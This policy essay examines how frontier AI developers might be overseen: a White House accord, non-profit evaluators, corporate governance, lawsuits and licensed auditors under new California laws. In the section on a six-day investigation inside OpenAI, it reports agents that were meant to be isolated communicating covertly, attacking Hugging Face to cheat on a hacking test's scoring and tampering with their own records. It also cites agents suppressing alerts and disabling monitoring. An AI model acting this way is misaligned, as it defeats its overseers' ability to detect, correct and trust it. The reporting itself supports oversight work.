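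Existing law offers some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, limits damages for certain joint research and standards work, but Holland & Knight's lawyers think its protection is only partial. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

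Critics of the companies agreed with the administration on this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it too supports safety talks under a different structure. The concern about the request's breadth is reasonable. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products can easily end up discussing prices, and a limit on speed protects whoever is ahead when it begins. A narrow exemption for specific safety measures, with officials present and an expiry date, would carry less of that risk. The government would have to write and supervise the exemption, so even the companies' plan to police themselves depends on a state that can tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

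Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting to build public confidence. He is probably right about work on tests, incident reports and evaluators, since companies in many industries cooperate on safety standards without trouble. Agreements to limit what companies build and how quickly carry the greatest legal risk, and they are also the promises that matter most in a race.

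Companies can also influence one another without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It raises few antitrust problems because each company still makes its own decision. However, the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company, and the method can spread only practices that job candidates know and care about. The same essay calls for legislation that would include speed limits and pacing, so he evidently doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough.

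### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Apart from the signatures it fills one page. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These must cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
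2. **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A writer in the National Law Review notes that the Accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise it and no rules on who counts as an independent auditor or what an auditor must test. The writer and PYMNTS both note that companies do not have to publish their audits. The September text set no deadlines. Trump called the promises morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

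On paper, the Accord improves on Responsible Care as King and Lenox studied it, because outsiders will check the companies' claims. INPO also keeps its reports from the public, so secrecy alone needn't ruin the scheme. People may speak more openly to a reviewer who won't publish what they say. But the NRC has its own inspectors and can close a plant. If an AI auditor finds something alarming and the board ignores it, nobody named in the Accord has the power to do anything.

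The Accord's supporters make a reasonable case for starting this way. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the Accord because it can change as fast as AI does and might catch faulty procedures before anyone gets hurt. Companies may choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license them. The analysis also predicts that audits will help courts tell recklessness from bad luck after an accident, which would help victims, who must otherwise work out for themselves what a careful developer would have done. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to put the steps into legislation later.

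The critics' best point is about auditors' independence. The National Law Review article observes that an auditor hired and paid by the company is in a different position from one appointed by a government agency. Cato's analysis raises another problem, that a new frontier developer might decline to sign. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but aren't among the six signatories, and no Chinese company has signed either. Cato's analysis suggests that courts might eventually treat the Accord as the normal standard of care for everyone, but this would take lawsuits and time.

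Nvidia, which also signed, sells chips to many of the other signatories. It could punish a company that cheated by refusing to sell to it, a kind of penalty the scheme lacks. But if Nvidia agreed with that company's competitors to do this, they might all face an antitrust suit for organising a boycott.

Some supporters argue that companies already risk a penalty if they break the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never has one may be deceiving them. On this view, signing was voluntary, but the companies that signed can't safely ignore their promises. This is a real advantage over the promises of the Frontier Model Forum's early days, provided that a broken promise is easy to recognise. A company's claim to have an outside auditor is either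 true or false, but lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls are "robust", the word used in the Accord.

The FTC is also slow, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It typically gets an order and can seek a penalty if the company breaks it. Facebook settled an FTC case about its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 the agency announced a $5 billion penalty for violating the settlement. Cato's analysts worry instead about too much enforcement, since nothing in the Accord limits what the government may do to a company it considers in breach. They fear a president could use the vague wording to punish companies he dislikes. Both worries could be right, since the government could enforce too little against the president's friends and too much against his opponents.

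The government's follow-up began slowly. On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by November, but the Accord deserves little credit for this because Amodei had promised it before the Accord existed.

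CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies met the task force again on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December they are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dates make it easier to check whether a company is following the Accord, for example by seeing whether it has hired auditors on time. The commitment to a board meeting is less firm, because a company that misses a date it only aimed for hasn't clearly deceived anyone, and the FTC would have a weak case against it.

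## Whether non-profits have the power

Most of the outside groups that check AI companies' work are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The LessWrong commenter thought that such groups had no power to protect the public. That is true if power means giving a company orders, which a non-profit can't do unless it controls the company. But a non-profit can pay for research, find out what a company is doing, hold shares in it or take it to court. A company can often refuse to cooperate, and when it can't, that is usually because of a law.

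### What donors can afford

Nobody keeps an official count of charitable spending on AI safety, but informal estimates for 2023 and 2024 were around $100 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it on data centres for AI. That is more than 7,000 times the estimated charitable spending.

Donations have probably grown since then, and they may grow much more because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But even $5 billion a year would be less than 1% of what the four companies planned to spend, and much of the new money would come from people who got rich by building AI.

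Companies may outspend donors on safety as well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, about four times the estimate for all donors.

The gap matters less for research than one might expect from these figures. A discovery is a best-shot good, so a small team can supply it for everyone. At $250,000 each, $100 million would pay for 400 researchers. Donors can also pay for work a company would rather not see, such as a test its own model is likely to fail.

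### Paying for a public good without taxes

Donors are only one source of money. A commercial radio station gives its programmes to everyone in range and pays for them by selling advertising. Some suppliers have even charged for what looks like a pure public good, most famously the lighthouse.

Economists long used the lighthouse as an example of a service that government must provide, since a ship can steer by the light without paying for it. In *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974), Ronald Coase found that private owners ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820. They charged each ship a toll when it came into port, based on its size and the lights it had passed.

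Critics, including the law professor David Van Zandt, replied that these tolls depended on public authority. An owner needed a grant from the Crown that set the toll and obliged ships to pay, and customs officials often collected the money. Coase himself had described the grants, and saw the government's role as establishing and enforcing a property right. I think the critics are right. Private people built and ran the lights, but the state made the captains pay. So the owners were more like the licensed garages that test British cars than like a charity.

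Alex Tabarrok, the economist who doubts that governments will regulate AI well, proposed a way in 1998 to raise money without a toll. It builds on the assurance contract, in which people pledge money, as on Kickstarter, and pay only if enough others pledge too. But someone who expects the drive to fail has no reason to pledge, and if everybody expects that, it does fail. Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, under which everyone who pledged gets a small bonus if the drive falls short.

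Suppose ten donors each value a safety test at $15, and the test costs $100 to make. The organiser asks each for $10, needs all ten to pledge, and promises $1 to everyone who pledged if the drive fails. Each donor then faces these results:

| | The other nine all pledge | At least one of the others doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor pledges** | Gains $5 ($15 − $10) | Gains $1 |
| **Donor doesn't pledge** | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

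Pledging is better whatever the others do, so all ten pledge and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. The organiser could even ask for $12 each and keep $20 as profit.

The scheme works because the drive fails if a single donor stays out. If an eleventh person also wanted the test and the drive still needed only ten pledges, a donor who expected ten others to pledge would do better to keep the $10 and benefit from the test for free. The organiser also has to know roughly how much people value the test. A donor who valued it at only $6 would lose $4 by joining nine others, and could make the drive fail by refusing. Nobody could collect pledges from billions of beneficiaries, so the method suits a few dozen foundations, hospitals or insurers better than the general public.

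Within those limits, non-profits could pay for research, because researchers will do the work if someone pays them. Paying developers to give up profitable risks would be much harder. In the earlier example, a company earned $6 billion by releasing a model a month early. Donors who give $100 million a year would need 60 years to match that sum, and a second company with a similar model could then ask for the same payment. Paying companies not to do dangerous things also gives them a reason to threaten to do them.

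The developers could instead sign an assurance contract under which all ten pause if all ten sign. Suppose a joint pause is worth $5 billion to one developer, but it expects to make $6 billion by racing. If the other nine sign, it gets $5 billion by signing and $6 billion by refusing, so it refuses. A bigger bonus would not persuade it to sign, because nobody receives the bonus when everyone signs. The bonus helps people who want the good but doubt that others will pay, whereas this developer prefers racing to a joint pause. If the contract required only nine signatures, the tenth company would keep racing while the others paused.

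The donors' promises are also easier to enforce, because a bank can hold their $10 until the drive ends. A promise not to train a model leaves a bank nothing to hold, so a court would have to enforce it, if the antitrust laws allowed the contract at all.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Finding out what a company's models have done takes far less money than changing what the company does, but someone has to open the door. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let in two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they could see over six days on OpenAI's premises:

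- about 1,300 records of what individual AI agents had done, with the agents' unedited reasoning
- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another
- nine OpenAI researchers, with whom they spoke in some depth

They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. A safety check that assumes each agent works alone would miss much of this behavior.

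The investigation covered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including one OpenAI had asked for. It didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the company's safeguards and repairs worked, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

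OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. Because they had so much to read, they left most of it to AI agents, which made errors. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

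A footnote in the report shows the non-profits' position more clearly than any of these limits. Wijk and colleagues disclose there that, while drafting the report, they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for the disclosure. But a tax inspector doesn't face this pressure, because tax inspectors don't depend on being invited.

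The investigators did have some power, though. OpenAI had first planned for two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data in their early drafts, it invited them back twice and gave them much more. A company that wants the public to believe a report has a reason to fill the gaps that investigators would otherwise list in it.

One reader of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets. The Board is the federal agency that investigates plane crashes in the United States, and airlines can't turn it away. The reader suggested a law requiring AI companies to accept investigators after serious incidents.

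California has since shown that a state's power to compel answers can add to what a non-profit learns. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. Still, METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded the question of whether other such incidents had occurred.

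### Evaluators with their own desks

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them about the same access as an employee. Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR may say in public whether it thinks they were justified. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers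 could publish, so Anthropic appears to have given up some of the control it wanted.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, and it is the main reason to want non-profits in the role.

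Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and defined the three levels of access itself.

OpenAI named its own four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to what each assessment needs. The terms vary a good deal:

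| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
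| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its project as an initial exercise, and each of the four projects could turn up something useful. But the evaluators have less access than employees do. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

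Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the work but noted that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that OpenAI had a say in much of what the evaluators could investigate. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but the published terms support its complaint.

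In October OpenAI had also dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo or METR.

The evaluators' best protection is the right to describe what they couldn't see. Apollo can't publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its findings. Apollo's four months run into 2027, so nobody yet knows how much it will be able to publish.

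Even a frank report can't stop anything unless customers, employees, investors or officials act on it. Officials sometimes do. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own findings that its agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A prosecutor could use an evaluator's report in the same way.

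### OpenAI's non-profit

An owner doesn't need to ask for access, and a non-profit has controlled OpenAI since the company was founded in 2015. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it put its business in a subsidiary governed by the non-profit's board. Formally, that board could dismiss the chief executive or stop a product, and the investors had no vote.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff threatened to leave, and they could easily have done so because Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

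OpenAI's board had all the legal power it needed. It could have held out and let the staff leave, but they would then have built much the same models at Microsoft. The board's authority over OpenAI depended on the staff choosing to stay, and no court could order them to.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety. Employees might side with a board that showed them a dangerous model, but the directors in 2023 gave almost no reasons in public, which made it hard to support them.

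At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, and of California, where it has its headquarters, could object because they supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed a new version that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. The attorneys general also secured several conditions:

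- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, and can stop the release of a model.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes safety and security as the "narrow domain" in which the non-profit kept total control. Control of this domain is useful because it covers the harms that matter most here. A non-profit that can stop a release has power over a frontier developer, and this one has kept that power largely because two state officials insisted on it.

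The Foundation might not use this power. At the time of the restructuring, nearly everyone on its board also sat on OpenAI's board. The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so a pause that cut their 2025 value by 1% would cost it $1.3 billion, or about 13 times what donors were giving to AI safety in a year.

Other non-profits could do little about the deal except complain. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's trial against Altman, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to reconsider the deal in light of new evidence, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports. When Bonta sued in November over the Hugging Face attack, he named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company.

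### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of placing itself under a charity. The trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special class of shares whose main use is to elect directors. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would at first choose one of five directors, and later a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic must also warn the trustees before taking certain steps that could greatly change the company.

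A majority of directors can replace a chief executive, so the power to choose that majority is real, and the trustees don't need new permission each time they use it. Corporate law protects it as it protects any shareholder's vote. But the trustees don't run the company and can't order a pause or block a policy themselves. The directors they choose have to weigh investors' interests along with the company's public purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the trust was in place.

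The shareholders can also take the power away. Under the original terms, a large enough majority can change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and the majority needed rises as the trust's power grows. Anthropic understandably included this as a safeguard in case the untested design went wrong. But it leaves the trust weaker against a decision's opponents when nearly all investors hate the decision than when they mildly dislike it, and they might well hate an expensive halt to training.

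Like OpenAI's board, Anthropic's trustees would need enough of the staff to accept their decision if they removed the company's leaders over a dangerous model. They are probably in a better position than OpenAI's directors were, because Anthropic recruits people who care about safety and tells them about the trust from the start, though this is untested.

### Taking a developer to court

A lawsuit is the only power here that a non-profit can use against an opponent who refuses to cooperate. In 1983 scientists at the University of California planned to spray potato plants with bacteria they had genetically altered to protect the crop from frost. The National Institutes of Health, a federal research agency, had approved the experiment. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a small non-profit led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, arguing that the agency had not properly studied the environmental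 risks.

A federal judge blocked the experiment in 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court upheld the block but lifted his broader ban on approving similar experiments. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, after more government review.

Rifkin's small charity delayed a new technology for about three years against the wishes of a large university and a federal agency. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that non-profits have no power. But the charity won because the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, which gave it grounds to challenge the government's approval. A US developer needs no such approval to train an AI model, so a non-profit could not challenge the training in the same way.

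A non-profit that sues the developer itself must show that it has a right to bring the case. Federal courts generally require an actual or imminent injury to the plaintiff or its members, and a small chance of catastrophe for everyone may not count. California's suit against OpenAI relies on state laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, both of which Bonta can use on the public's behalf. A private group can sue over a public nuisance only if the nuisance has harmed it in some special way, and over unfair practices only if it has lost money or property.

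The second of those restrictions dates from 2004. Until then, any group in California could sue over unfair competition on behalf of the general public. Voters ended that right after some lawyers used the law to pressure small businesses into settlements. Legislators could give non-profits a similar right to sue only frontier developers, which would expose very few companies to abusive suits and wouldn't require the state to hire inspectors.

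## Private auditors licensed by government

A state that doesn't want to employ its own inspectors can license private ones, as Britain does with the garages that test its cars. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out how a government might do this for AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was then affiliated with OpenAI and the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies the scheme would cover.

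Hadfield and Clark think politicians, officials and judges seldom understand AI well enough to write detailed rules for it. They think companies do, but that if companies write the rules, nobody accountable to voters decides how much risk the public should bear. They would therefore let government choose the goals and leave the methods to specialists.

### A market in regulators

Their scheme works like this:

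1. Government sets an outcome, such as a ceiling on how often a bank's AI system approves fraudulent payments, or a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private bodies apply for licences to act as regulators. Government grants a licence if the applicant can show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, checks that its clients follow them and penalises those that don't. It might, for example, build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.
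5. Government supervises the regulators and can revoke their licences.

These regulators would do more than an auditor, who checks a company and reports on it but can't punish it. They would also compete for clients. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will lead the regulators to invest in tools that government would be unlikely to build. A successful regulator could work in many countries, with a licence from each.

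The scheme suits payment fraud better than catastrophe, because a bank has enough fraud for officials to count. Suppose six frontier developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 55%. If a better regulator had cut each developer's risk to 0.1%, the chance would be 94%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the developers' regulators were effective, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

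Government would have to judge applicants by their methods instead, which takes some of the expertise it is supposed to lack. But judging a test is easier than inventing one. Officials could hide a fault in a model and see which applicants find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

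A licensed auditor can do little without inside access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features standard in older industries.

### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies and let developers choose whether to be overseen by one of them. The body would check that the developer meets a higher standard of care. In return, victims couldn't bring tort claims against the developer over what its customers do with its models. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

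Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies instead of individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and a legal threshold meant for the most powerful models soon covers ordinary ones. Since only a few companies work at the frontier, he thinks the state can keep track of them without much more capacity. A private body could also pass safety information between competitors, who would risk an antitrust suit if they shared it directly.

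Whether a developer opts in depends on how much it fears being sued. If the extra precautions and audits cost $150 million a year, a big developer that expects $200 million a year in misuse claims would join, while a smaller one that expects $20 million would stay out. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe also has less reason to seek protection from claims it would escape through bankruptcy, so the developers that most need oversight may go without it.

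Ball's trade is reasonable if the private body is strict, but if it is lax, the public loses the deterrent of lawsuits and gets little in exchange. The protection he describes might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the models acted without any customer misusing them. This limit strengthens his proposal, since a developer would remain fully liable for what its systems did on their own.

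### What California enacted

California had considered requiring audits several times before 2026. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A 2025 bill, SB 53, originally required audits from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. The rest of the bill became law.

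SB 813 began much closer to Ball's plan. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. This protection was broader than Ball's, which would cover only customers' misuse. Another California Assembly analysis describes a 2026 draft that included a state commission on AI standards and safety. Both the immunity and the commission were later dropped.

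Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The table is based on the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it creates** | A public registry of AI auditors | A state credential, "independent verification organization" (IVO) |
| **Who needs it** | From January 2029, anyone who audits whether a company's controls meet state law | Nobody |
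| **Payment by the audited company** | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not if it depends on the result |
| **What the state can do to a bad auditor** | Remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general | Suspend or end its credential |
| **What the auditor sends the state** | Details of its business and procedures | A yearly report on its methods and independence |

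California has decided who may do the audits, but neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit", and its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework.

Developers' main incentive to get an audit is that it may help them in court. Under California's wording, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though they find the phrase unclear. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill that would go further, with courts presuming that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. California's wording protects victims better but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. An audit might even hurt a company in court if the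 company ignored a fault the auditors found.

AB 1405 has some good rules on independence. Auditors may not check their own work, and must record what they couldn't examine and where their evidence was limited. They may not audit a company if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, might struggle to pass that test.

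But auditors don't have to give their report to anyone except the company they audited, so the public and the state may not learn what they found. A draft of the law barred auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it. The enacted law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer still has a reason to audit it leniently.

On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to set criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the statute requires, and to complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). He also asked experts to consider placing auditors inside the companies (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

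Their report, published in November, recommends most of what the two laws leave out. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The report has no legal force until legislators act on it.

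A small circle of people has promoted this approach. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts behind the November report. Her co-author Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his plan. These ties don't make the idea wrong, but they make its supporters' agreement weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately.

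### Illinois and Congress

Illinois will make audits mandatory from 2028, a step California avoided. This requirement creates demand for auditors, which a credential alone may not do. If the audits are superficial, Illinois officials could use California's existing criteria to demand better auditors.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has clauses on audits and on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Its drafters were still rewriting those clauses in November 2026, so it is not yet clear how demanding the federal audits would be. One national rule would spare developers a different audit for every state. But if Congress overrode state audit laws and required less than Illinois does, the public would be less protected than if Congress had done nothing. Salib recommends that critics compare a bill with what would otherwise exist, which in this case now includes Illinois's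 law.

### When the company hires its own auditor

California lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as the White House Accord does. The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep such an auditor honest.

Suppose a licensed auditor has five clients, each worth $100 million in future fees. If it reports that one client's model is dangerous, that client leaves and the auditor loses $100 million. If it falsely passes the model and the state finds out, it loses its licence and all $500 million. The auditor therefore makes more money by being honest only if the state would catch more than one false pass in five. With two clients, the state would have to catch more than half. With one client, the threat of losing its licence gives the auditor no financial reason to be honest, because reporting the danger would certainly lose it all its business and a false pass might not.

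The number of clients matters because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The example leaves out conscience and reputation, which probably count for a lot at a non-profit such as METR. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member, Rif Saurous, told California senators that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

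Economists have tested what happens when someone removes the pressure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For two years, about half of the factories, chosen at random, worked under a new system:

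- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and other particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making them up.

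Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest when the factory wasn't their employer. The factories also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The regulator could act on truthful reports by ordering a factory to close and having its water and electricity cut off.

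The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the fee or the repeated measurements. Frontier models are also harder to check than chimney smoke. A technician can measure smoke again in an afternoon, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. The state could still repeat a sample of an auditor's tests if it had access to the same model, which would catch invented results but might miss honest mistakes.

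Credit-rating agencies are an even closer precedent, because they had official recognition and customers who needed them. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, recognised certain agencies, and many rules for banks, insurers and funds came to depend on their grades. The company issuing a bond usually chose and paid the agency that graded it. Before 2008, an issuer of mortgage-backed bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the one whose view it liked.

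The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 the credit rating agency Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. Conflicts of interest were part of the reason, but rating agencies also assumed in their models that house prices would not fall sharply across the country. AI auditors could share a mistaken assumption too, and having several of them would not help if they all used the same tests.

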